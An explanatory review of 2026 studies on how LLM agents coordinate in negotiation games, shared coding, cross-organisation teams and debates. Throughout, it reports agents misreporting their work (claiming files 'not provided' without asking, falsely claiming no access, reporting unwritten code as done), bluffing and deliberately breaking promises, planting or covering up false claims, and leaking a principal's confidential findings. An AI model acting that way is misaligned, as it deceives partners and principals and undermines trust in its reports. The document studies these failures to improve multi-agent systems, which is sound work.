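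The other label, "agreement abandonment", applies when an agent publicly states a specific plan and then buys something materially different without warning. The judge found this in 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of void rounds. The label can also apply when the partner never accepted the plan, as with a statement like "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone", so some of these cases involve no shared commitment.

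In the pairing that saw all the projects, misaligned mental models fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but agreement abandonment barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. Apparently, agents can know exactly what their partner needs and still fail to do what they said they would.

The labels are only moderately reliable. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.53 for misaligned mental models and 0.63 for agreement abandonment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.63 figure is rough because the people found only eight abandoned agreements in that sample. The fall in misaligned mental models is too large to be explained by such labelling errors. The change in abandonment is less certain because, with 480 rounds in each condition, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three.

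Inferring an agent's decision from free text can also exaggerate inconsistency. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusions models reached in their reasoning with what they then did. When software extracted the conclusions from ordinary prose, two models seemed to contradict themselves in 26.4% and 22.0% of decisions. When the models marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. A judge that has to interpret vague promises faces a similar problem, although a promise to a partner is different from a private conclusion.

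### Forgetting or defecting

Yao and colleagues suggest that agents abandon agreements because they fail to retrieve them as constraints when deciding what to buy. The agreement is still in the agent's context, but the agent plans its purchase as if there were no agreement. The researchers call this a failure of referential binding, the process of connecting words such as "I'll take 6 stone" to a particular agent, resource and later action.

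One transcript fits this explanation well. An agent offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and requested exactly that. The first agent then recalculated its own purchase. Its best project earned 9 points from 1 stone and 5 wood, so it requested 2 stone and all 10 available wood to run the project twice. Together the agents had requested 12 wood, more than the supply, and both scored zero. In its private reasoning, the first agent mentioned that its partner would take stone "as discussed", but not that its partner would also take wood.

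In another game, an agent proposed to take 6 stone and leave its partner 4, and the partner agreed. The agent had the same project as in the constructed instance, so the plan would have earned it 18 points. It then noticed that three runs would earn 27, decided that this was "much better than splitting stone", and asked for all 10. The agent announced the change in its last message, but the partner had already submitted its purchase. The agent also invited the partner to use "the remaining stone", although there would be none.

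The rival explanation, that agents break agreements on purpose because they expect to gain, doesn't account for either purchase very well on its own. The second agent clearly wanted the extra points, but the agreed shares used up the whole supply of the contested resource, so taking more could benefit an agent only if its partner took less than its share. A selfish agent that remembered the agreement and expected its partner to keep it would have kept it too. In other scenarios, an agent can gain by breaking an agreement, for instance by switching to a more valuable resource that its partner doesn't want.

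A third transcript looks much more like deliberate defection. An agent wrote privately that its partner had lied about an earlier purchase and couldn't be trusted. It then told the partner it was leaning toward fibre, but bought 9 silicon and no fibre. Yao and colleagues chose this transcript as their representative example of agreement abandonment, although nothing in it suggests that the agent forgot.

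The instructions may have encouraged such behaviour. They told each agent to maximise its own reward, and one of the sample replies included the private thought "I should bluff," so an agent could reasonably conclude that bluffing was part of the game. The full-information test doesn't show whether agents forgot their promises or chose to break them, since seeing the partner's projects would neither help an agent remember its promise nor remove a reason to break it. Yao and colleagues leave this question to future work.

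Other experiments show that models can break a promise even when it is stated in their prompt. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-off games where the prompt included what the model had publicly announced it would do. On average, the models did something else in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was also 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.7% for GPT-5 mini, both of which played the negotiation game. Lack of access to the promise can't explain these results. But the researchers had assigned the promises, so a model had less reason to keep them than to keep an agreement it had negotiated itself.

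Many of these broken promises did no harm. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% when their gain would come at the group's expense. In most cases, the model's reasoning did not mention that it was breaking a promise. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the model hadn't noticed. Still, the model may have the promise in its context but pick the action with the highest payoff without considering the promise, which falls between forgetting it and deliberately breaking it.

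A better way to tell the cases apart is to record an agent's intention before it makes a promise. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent in a group of five wrote a private plan, announced an action, and then acted with both in view. In the Diner's Dilemma, where diners who split the bill equally are each tempted to order an expensive dish, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements and had nearly always planned to. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must accept a loss or everyone loses more, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but none in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who made the least effort.

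The same method would work in the negotiation game. If an agent privately plans to buy 10 stone and then promises to take 6, it is bluffing. If it plans to buy 6, promises 6 and buys 10, it has either changed its mind or forgotten the promise. The prompts Yao and colleagues used to ask for the purchase did not mention the agreement, and restating the agreed split there could help separate these last two cases. If the reminder prevented most of the broken agreements, forgetting would be the likelier cause.

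Agents can also disagree about what a promise means. *When Agents Lie* put one Llama-4-Maverick agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama behaved as if announcements were binding. When the GPT agents said they would order the cheap dish, Llama ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. Llama earned an average of 0.82 points per round and the GPT agents 2.37, a gap that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Under joint-intention theory, an agent that drops a shared plan must warn its partners, but models from different companies may not share even that expectation.

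The negotiation study did not include flagship models or human pairs, so it can't show whether stronger models would keep their agreements or how often people would break theirs under the same rules. Nobody appears to have replicated it. Evidence from newer models is anecdotal. *From Apology to Action* (2026) presents selected exchanges. In one, GPT-5.5 told its partner that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both agents then cooperated. In another, a Claude model proposed mutual cooperation but then defected while its partner cooperated.

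Agreements can also fail without anyone breaking them. In one case from *TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade negotiations between countries, two agents reached a broad verbal deal to help one country export more machinery. The software applies a deal only if it can turn it into valid terms, such as a tariff or an export share. Either the software rejected this deal or the deal's terms were too weak to change much, and the country's shortfall against its export target fell only from 0.24 to 0.21. A narrower deal with precise terms would have been more useful, even if the negotiation had sounded less friendly.

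## Wrong expectations about a partner's work: evidence from shared coding

In the negotiation game, some agents did something other than what they had announced. An agent can also keep its promise and still spoil the joint result because it is wrong about what its partner is doing. Shared coding is a good place to look for this because each agent's code depends on code that the other is changing, and tests can show whether the combined program works.

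### Two agents, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of agents on 652 coding tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task is to add two features to the same library. Each agent receives the description of one feature and works on its own copy of the code, so it cannot see its partner's assignment or changes. The agents can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the result. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

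The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to make sure that they were compatible. But in 77.3% of tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict with each other, so the agents can't simply ignore each other. For comparison, a single agent did both features:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
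|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report a 25% success rate for GPT-5 and Sonnet pairs, roughly half that of a single agent. The percentages in the table come from their detailed counts, which are slightly more favorable to the pairs. The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

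On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is normal if each new agent brings a new feature, since more features have to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of working, 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below that, although the 46 tasks came from only three sets of features.

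The single agent has a clear advantage because it reads both descriptions, but the split doesn't seem to make the tasks hard for everyone. In a later version of the paper, for the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair, so weak coding can't fully explain the failures.

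### Agreeing on lines but not on design

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps messaging each other. This reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two patches change the same part of a file and the software can't determine which version to keep. But pairs that could send messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't.

Messages did not raise the final success rate, partly because software could repair many of the conflicts anyway. With GPT-5, an ordinary merge produced working code in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. When an ordinary merge failed, the researchers' software tried keeping both agents' versions of the disputed lines, then used a small model to resolve any remaining conflicts. After these steps, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages.

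Early, specific messages were associated with fewer conflicts. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Pairs without conflicts sent 2.04 plans for every question, compared with 1.31 for pairs with conflicts. Successful pairs also mentioned line numbers more often (32.6 times, compared with 22.5). These are correlations, and Khatua and colleagues regard the questions as a symptom of trouble rather than its cause.

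The agents' agreements were mostly about who would edit which part of a file, which Khatua and colleagues call "spatial" coordination. To produce a working program, the agents also had to agree on what the code should do, which the paper calls "semantic" coordination. One failed pair was extending a function that groups items, such as users by city, in the Python library Jinja. Agent 1 had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which should be off by default so that "CA" and "ca" count as the same place. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups.

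The two agents exchanged 10 messages, totalling over 3,000 words, and agreed on where to work (lines 1161–1230) and whose option would come first. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 included both options in its own patch. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Agent 1 had said earlier that the default should match the library's sort function, where it is off by default, but did not correct the report. In Clark and Brennan's terms, Agent 2 had given good evidence of what it understood, which showed a misunderstanding that Agent 1 could have repaired with one short message.

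The instructions probably contributed to this. They required the agents to prevent merge conflicts and told them to "coordinate line-by-line" so that their edits would not overlap. They also asked the agents to share their approach early, but didn't mention names, default values or behaviour. The study therefore can't show how much attention agents would give to design without instructions to coordinate by line.

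Line-level agreement may not help at all when the edits are in different places. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One programmer adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price to speed up later lookups, and changes the existing update function to delete a price's copy whenever it changes that price. Another adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each patch works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and the new function then cuts it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100. The first patch introduced a rule that every price update must clear the cached copy, and the second programmer did not know about it.

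Xia and colleagues measured how much one message could help in such cases. They wrote scripts that changed 12 real functions in Django, a web framework, for instance by renaming them or requiring an extra input. GPT-5.5, unaware of the changes, then wrote code that used the functions. The combined patches failed in 105 of 108 runs. When GPT-5.5 first received a short message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs recovered. The message accurately described finished work, and a partner who is still coding often can't provide such a message.

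The same study also tested 417 pairs of real Django changes that people had already reviewed and accepted, and only one of 834 runs failed because the two changes were combined. Human reviewers had probably made those changes compatible beforehand. The 97% failure rate on the constructed tasks shows what happens when an agent's information is out of date, but not how often it is out of date. Controlling the order of work is one way to keep agents from relying on outdated information, and *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem.

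### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs by hand to find out why they failed. They attributed 42% of the failures to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication.

In an expectation failure, an agent has been told what its partner is doing but works as if the partner were not doing it. In one run, agent A announced that it would edit `prompts.py` and call a function that B would provide. B said exactly where it would insert the related code. The merge still failed because A wrote its part as though B's code would not exist.

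A commitment failure occurs when an agent doesn't do what it promised. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function, at lines 100–104, and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't inspect the agent's copy of the code. Missing code doesn't prove that the agent never wrote it, because code can also disappear during a merge. In another run, one agent's rewrite removed its partner's additions without causing a conflict.

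In the communication example, agent A asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" B never answered, and both kept working from assumptions that might be incompatible. These agents never had the kind of shared information that the agents in the expectation example had but failed to use.

These shares represent 21, 16 and 13 runs. With so few, the true share of expectation failures could be from about 29% to 56%, and the order of the three causes could easily change. The categories also overlap, since an agent that ignores its partner's question may also be relying on a wrong expectation. The later version of the paper combines broken commitments and wrong expectations into one category and adds another for trouble using version control tools to coordinate.

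The cause of a coordination failure can be hard to identify. In one exchange, Agent A was adding a pattern for recognising ID codes and warned Agent B, in capitals, that there would be a conflict if B added it too. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) presents this as B disregarding a warning, which human colleagues would avoid doing for social reasons. But B may have been trying to prevent the conflict by putting the same text in both copies, which works if the text is identical. B's version left out the curly braces in A's pattern, and the tests for A's feature failed.

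Khatua and colleagues suggest that expectation failures have a deeper cause, which they call the trust paradox. Training makes models cautious about claims they can't verify, because users sometimes try to mislead them. But an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on such claims. If A reports that it has added some code at line 50, B may check line 50 in its own copy and not find it.

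The study doesn't test this hypothesis, which also doesn't fit the missing check, where the partner believed a claim too readily. A simpler possibility is that the agent reads its partner's message once but rereads its own copy of the code many times, and that copy never contains the partner's changes. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Telling agents that their partner's reports are reliable should help if distrust is the problem, while reminding them of the partner's plan before each edit should help more if they give the message too little weight because they see the code more often.

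### Newer models and better-organised teams

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are now old, and later tests changed both the models and how the agents were organized. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. Two peer agents that could share code through Git, a version control tool, succeeded in 51% of the tasks with a result. A single agent succeeded in 56%, and a team whose lead agent combined both features into one program succeeded in 61–62%.

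Sharing code helped a great deal but caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of the Git runs, both agents submitted identical patches. CooperBench explains that they had copied each other's work until only one of the two features was left. When the patches conflicted, the software applied only the first agent's patch, so the second feature was lost. The lead's advantage came largely from combining the agents' work itself, which took about two minutes after its partner had finished.

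The project also removed parts of the team's setup one at a time on a subset of 50 tasks. The full team succeeded in 31 of 50. The team succeeded in 15 of 46 without a shared scratchpad and in 20 of 48 without a shared task list. Removing a formal system of requests and replies did not lower the success rate (35 of 50). Written records that both agents could consult seem to have mattered more than rules for conversation.

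Du, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *RELIC* that two peers without a lead scored higher. Their system, Relic, lets agents turn recurring problems into rules. An agent proposes a rule, the system checks that it rests on visible evidence, and the rule then goes through the team's approval process. If it is adopted, software applies it to later work, including work by agents that join afterwards. In one project, after repeated integration failures, an agent proposed requiring any change to a shared interface to match the written specification and have up-to-date test results. The team adopted the rule nine steps later, and the software enforced it 211 times.

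The headline comparison is 371 successes out of 469 for Relic, 349 for the team with a lead and 277 for peers with Git. The last two are the GPT-5.5 runs from May, but Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Du and colleagues had also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as defective, and the result depends on that choice:

| Arrangement | Model | All tasks with a Relic result (616) | After exclusions (469) |
|---|---|---|---|
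| Peers with Git | GPT-5.5 | 317 (51%) | 277 (59%) |
| One agent | GPT-5.5 | 350 (57%) | 311 (66%) |
| Team with a lead | GPT-5.5 | 391 (63%) | 349 (74%) |
| Relic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 388 (63%) | 371 (79%) |

Many of the exclusions look reasonable. In one task, an option was `compress` in the description but `compression` in the hidden tests, so no agent could have known the right name. However, Relic had done badly on the excluded tasks. By subtraction, 147 of them had a Relic result, and Relic had passed 17 of these while the GPT-5.5 team had passed 42. Du and colleagues also carried out the audit while Relic was running. Relic's lead over the team is therefore weak evidence. The gap between one agent and two peers is stronger evidence because it remains after the exclusions.

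A smaller test avoids the difference in models by using Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort throughout. Of 47 tasks, a single agent succeeded in 26, two ordinary peers in 13 and two peers with Relic in 28. The Relic pair's lead of two over the single agent could easily be chance, but its lead of 15 over the ordinary peers probably isn't. The researchers chose the tasks without regard to Relic's results.

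It is less clear which part of Relic caused this. Its agents also reviewed each other's changes, tested the combined code and signed off on one shared version before submitting it. Ordinary peers may do none of these things, and the test didn't include a version of Relic that kept these steps but dropped the rules.

Du and colleagues isolated the effect of the rules in a separate study of larger software projects. Teams that could make rules fully met 19.8% of the groups of related requirements, compared with 14.1% for otherwise identical teams that couldn't, but they used about 70% more tokens. In another experiment, new agents passed 25.4% of tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also applied them. The rules seem to help, but these gains are much smaller than the jump from 13 to 28.

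### Models or organisation?

The clearest clue comes from a CooperBench (2026) follow-up on 50 tasks. GPT-5.5 agents that could send messages but not share code succeeded in 13 of 48 tasks (27%), almost the same as GPT-5's 28% in the original study. A single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 51%, and peers that could share code through Git succeeded in 56%. The newer model was apparently no better at working from messages alone, and most of the improvement came from letting the agents see each other's code.

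This comparison is rough because the tasks, the harness and the treatment of merge conflicts all changed along with the model. The harness alone can reverse the result. In a different harness, peers with Git scored 42%, while a single agent scored 56%. The project estimates that scores on the 50 tasks vary by about 7 points by chance. In the 22 failures its researchers examined from the second harness, the patches merged cleanly and then broke, for example because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. The agents could now see each other's lines, but they still had not agreed on a design.

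Another study changed the organisation while holding the model fixed. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, had teams build ten web applications from scratch under ten team structures, with three rounds of feedback. The scores are out of 100 and averaged over the ten projects:

| Model | Weakest structure | Strongest structure |
|---|---|---|
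| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Agents claim jobs as they go (62.9) | Tests written first (80.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Open-source style review (69.2) | Agents rotate roles (86.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-source style review (69.9) | Pipeline of finished stages (87.6) |

Changing the structure moved a model's score by 17–18 points. Changing the model within one structure moved it by 12 points on average, with a range of 3 to 24. The comparison favours structure somewhat because there were ten structures and only three models. Most combinations also ran only once. Still, the pattern makes sense in light of CooperBench. A pipeline passes on finished work, so the next agent doesn't have to guess what it will look like. Writing the tests first lets every agent check the agreed behaviour by running them. In open-source style review, agents deal with their differences only after they have written their code.

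Organisation can't fix every failure, though. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-Flash, scored zero on the messaging project under all ten structures. Over half of the failed checks in the main study involved missing features or incomplete logic, which may have little to do with teamwork. Another 11% of the failed checks failed because something they depended on was broken, so one agent's mistake could cause a partner's correct work to fail. Ren and colleagues didn't compare the teams with an agent working alone, so their study can't show whether any team did better than one agent would have.

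The best evidence that models themselves have improved comes from games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) studied zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation between partners who have never met or agreed on a plan. Each agent wrote a program to play a cooperative game and tested the program only with copies of itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, an older method that learns by playing with itself scored 172 with its own partner and 36 with a stranger. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with their own partners and 196 with strangers.

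Newer models usually did better. In a version of the card game Yokai, programs playing with unfamiliar partners scored 4.3 when written by GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.5 when written by GPT-6 Astra and 6.9 when written by Claude Fable 5.1. Human pairs averaged 5.7 in an earlier study, but over only 25 games. Chirra and colleagues contrast their results with work in which models of the GPT-5.2 generation failed even at simple coordination games. But those models had to write their programs in one attempt, while the newer ones could run and revise theirs, so some of the gain again comes from the harness.

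The games test whether an agent can form a sensible expectation about a stranger, which CooperBench pairs often failed to do. The games make this easier because both programs are written for the same rules and score. The strangers in these figures also came from the same model, with the same defaults, although the programs worked across model families too. In CooperBench, neither agent has read the other's assignment, and the right code for one depends on choices the other is still making. A stronger model can guess those choices better, but it can't know them until its partner tells it or it sees the code.

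A fair answer would need tests of old and new models on the same coding tasks, each with messages alone, with shared code, and with someone responsible for the combined result. The newest models in the CooperBench comparisons so far are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Claim Plane* (2026) describes a design in which agents declare what they intend to change. It includes a plan for a trial on 30 CooperBench pairs, but the trial would compare arrangements rather than generations of models.

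## Accepting a partner's claims without checking

An agent can't always inspect the work behind a partner's claim, as with the missing check in CooperBench. Agents that work for different organisations usually can't, because each has files and permissions that the others lack. But even agents that read the same question and arguments build on each other's claims without testing them.

### Agents with private files and separate principals

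*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent worked in its own container, with private documents, tools and credentials, and acted for its own principal. Agents could look each other up in a directory and exchange messages. The scenarios ranged from legal memos, where all the agents had the same goal, to contract negotiations, where their principals' interests conflicted. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

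The researchers sorted what went wrong into 20 types of failure in four categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | An agent doesn't find out what a partner can do or supply | A lead writes to none of the specialists in its directory |
| Grounding and consistency | An agent has a wrong picture of what a partner holds, or their records disagree | A memo lists a file as "not provided" when a partner has it |
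| Verification | An agent accepts a claim unchecked, or doubts it and does nothing | An escrow agent takes a seller's word about a delivery address |
| Conduct and fidelity | An agent acts against its principal's interests or breaks the rules | A vendor's agent reveals confidential findings |

Whether a lead agent contacted its partners depended mostly on the wording of its task. Leads tended to write to a specialist when the task named the documents the specialist held, and often wrote to nobody when it didn't. In one legal task, the lead concluded that the four agents in its directory had "no role in this deliverable" and contacted none of them. A test that names each partner's files in the prompt therefore can't show whether an agent would look for them on its own.

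Some leads then reported material as unavailable when they had never asked for it. One lead, writing a memo about market shares, listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided". Two specialists had these files, but the lead had contacted neither. Another lead reviewed a zoning report without the text of the zoning law and wrote that nobody had supplied it. The only other agent in the scenario had the text, so the team had what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge of the law.

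Anyone who reads "not provided" will probably assume that the lead looked for the file, and so will adopt the lead's assumption. To tell mistakes from lies, Shekkizhar and colleagues had to compare the memos with logs of what each agent held and did.

Other leads asked for material but filed before it arrived, which happened more often in larger teams. In one run, the lead filed its memo after receiving one specialist's answer. The specialist with the expert report was still waiting to hear from a colleague, and its assessment never reached the lead. The memo scored 0.95 out of 1. The market-share memo scored 0.75 and the zoning memo 0.91, although their leads had contacted nobody. The scoring credited the content of the final document, much of which a lead could write from its own files.

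An agent's false claim about its own abilities can also stop a whole team. In one scenario, the team needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one analyst could reach the web. The analyst's built-in browsing tool was blocked, so it told the lead it had no access. It never tried a shell command, which worked for another analyst in a different run. The team scored zero. Shekkizhar and colleagues observed that when one agent wrongly reports having no access, the others tend to agree and stop trying.

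### Doubts that lead nowhere

The researchers found no run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test a partner's factual claim, though agents did sometimes rerun a partner's calculations. In a successful World Cup run, the coordinator praised the evidence as "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" but had opened none of the pages. The quotations in that run were genuine. In another run, an analyst presented reconstructed text as exact quotation, but withdrew the claim when its partner challenged it, even though the partner couldn't access the source.

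The set-up accounts for part of this result. An agent can't open a file in another company's container, and the automated tagging may have missed some checks. But the coordinator in the successful World Cup run had at least two partners with web access, and could have asked one to open a page that the other had quoted.

In an escrow dispute over $428, the buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The escrow platform's policy required a refund if the seller's delivery ZIP code didn't match the order. The seller's agent said that it matched but didn't give the code. Its own record listed 10001, while the order said 94110. The platform's agent noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers, yet it accepted the ZIP code claim without checking it and held the money instead of refunding it. The scenario had cast the seller's agent as covering up the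 problem but gave the platform's agent no such role.

In another scenario, a shopper's agent needed eight tents. The warehouse had 40, but the merchant's agent, which was also covering something up, said that only two were left and that more would take 18 days. The shopper's agent replied that this "does not add up", because a public shipping board listed cartons of the tents leaving the warehouse much sooner. The merchant's agent repeated its story, and the shopper's agent closed the task without a purchase.

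Agents may also lack the authority to act on what they notice. In a security scenario, an analyst told its lead that the lead had isolated the wrong machine. The lead refused to change the target, and the analyst then entered the lead's choice in the official record, although its own notes named the right machine. This fits the sepsis experiments, where a safety lead that could change any file helped more than reviewers.

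One cloud-services negotiation went better because of a simple grounding act. Before filing, the buyer's agent listed every term and asked the seller's agent to point out any difference, "so our two copies reconcile line by line". The seller's agent confirmed the terms, the buyer's agent reran the arithmetic, and both filed the same contract.

Matching records don't, however, guarantee that both agents behaved properly. In a dispute over poor service, a vendor's agent and a client's agent both filed a credit of $24,000 and a stricter uptime guarantee. The settlement passed all ten outcome checks, including checks on the size of the credit and whether the two amounts agreed, so the vendor's managers would have seen a perfect score. But their agent had broken their instructions by revealing the company's confidential findings about the cause of one incident to justify refusing part of the claim.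 A separate judge, which scored each agent's messages, gave the vendor's agent 4 out of 10.

Each company's models ran only in a harness that suited them, so this study cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. The researchers also designed the scenarios to expose failures. The study is therefore evidence of which failures occur, but not of how often they occur or which model is most prone to them. Checks did take place where a scenario's software ran them. *PCM* (2026) proposes including log records in messages to back each claim, since a signature shows only who sent the message.

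### How a discussion settles on a false premise

Agents that discuss a question for a single principal have no secrets to protect, but they can still adopt an unsupported claim. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives an example of four agents asked to name an Eminem album featuring Rihanna. One agent had a paragraph saying that she sings on "The Monster", from *The Marshall Mathers LP 2*. The agent didn't mention this and instead asserted a connection to a different album, *Recovery*. All four agents gave *Recovery* as their final answer. After training, one agent asked for the missing information, its partner supplied the fact from the paragraph, and all four answered correctly.

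Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for such patterns in 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. The agents were small and mid-sized open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most tasks, they first answered independently, then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise for up to four more rounds. The researchers labelled the errors in each debate and compared the failures with 500 debates that ended correctly:

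| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty reasoning or misread task | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Persistent wrong framing means agents keep a flawed interpretation after someone offers a correction or an alternative. Premature consensus means they agree on an answer without independently checking it. Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed debates, so Pitre and colleagues conclude that the two differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

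The contrast is probably exaggerated. The model that labelled the failed debates had a prompt that assumed failure, while the labelling procedure for the successful debates hid the outcome. A debate that ends with the right answer is also unlikely to be labelled as keeping a wrong framing to the end. Communication errors were more common in the successful debates (35% against 18%), which the researchers attribute to the difference in labelling procedure. They advise relying only on large gaps.

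The answer counts avoid this problem because they don't depend on the error labels. In six of the subject collections, the initial majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and the group recovered in about a third of these. When the initial majority was right, the group kept the right answer about 91% of the time. Debate mostly preserved the initial majority's view. Agents also grew more confident as they talked, by 10.5 points out of 100 in debates that ended wrongly and 5.5 in those that ended correctly. A group's stated confidence would therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to check its answer.

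Groups sometimes discarded a right answer that one of their members had already found. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), 53.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems were solved by at least one agent running on a small model, Ministral-3-8B, but the team answered only 20.7% correctly. Teams can't be expected to reach 53.0%, because they would have to know which agent to believe on each problem.

### Where the false claim gets its influence

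These debates don't show whether an unchecked claim caused the failure, because the agents might simply have shared the same mistake. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate, without instructing any of them to deceive. For comparison, the same number of agents received the passage but voted without talking. The study used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so the effects are larger than an average error would produce.

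With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote. On moral questions, it was 7–12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded partners who would otherwise have outvoted it. When most or all of the agents had read the passage, debate usually helped, by up to 24 points.

The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed more often and because of when it spoke. The agent wasn't unusually persuasive, since an agent that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than it adopted a dissenting answer from an uninformed partner. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in 0–17% when it spoke first. One of the study's two decision rules took the last speaker's answer as the group's, which may explain much of this difference.

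Honest agents can also keep spreading false evidence after the deceptive agent that planted it has left the group, as they did in *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026). An agent that joined later might hear the same claim from three partners and count them as three independent sources, even though the claim came from a single agent.

A careful argument in the transcript doesn't prove that an agent checked its partners' claims. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied cases where agents changed their answers. They made each agent answer immediately after reading its partners' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when agents had reconsidered alone. The gap was narrower for Llama 3.1 8B (52.4% versus 35.4%). In many cases, the agent's written reasoning therefore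 seems to have justified a choice it had already made. Discussion also produced more unanimous wrong answers than reconsidering alone, raising the rate by 3.1–7.4 points depending on the model.

The loss of disagreement matters because disagreement shows which decisions to check. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. After the models saw each other's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the discussion, at least one model had dissented from two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous.

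Most of this increase in agreement doesn't depend on copying. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as when they saw them. These figures cover only 291 of 600 pieces of code, because at least one judge gave an unreadable answer on each of the others, many of which were contested. Still, the advice to use the judges' first, independent answers to decide which ones to check is sound.

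In Pitre and colleagues' debates, when all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, before seeing each other's answers, that answer was right 82% of the time. Debates that went past the first round ended with the right answer 46% of the time. The longer debates surely included harder questions, so the gap doesn't measure the harm done by discussion. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that when debaters agreed before the final round, their answer was right between 67.9% and 94.9% of the time. A rule that stops the discussion as soon as everyone agrees would also accept the wrong answers.

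### More agents or more evidence

Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in one respect on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven, adding a supervisor, or assigning roles did not significantly reduce failures. This agrees with Heng's result that extra agents add no facts unless someone observes something new.

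Larger teams were also worse at using a correct minority answer. When the initial majority was wrong or the group went wrong later, an agent that had been right from the start could have corrected the result. By the researchers' counts, the correct minority prevailed in about 41% of such cases with three agents and 12% with seven. Some decline is expected because a lone correct agent faces two opponents in a team of three and six in a team of seven. Still, a developer can't assume that a larger team will adopt the answer of the one member that has checked.

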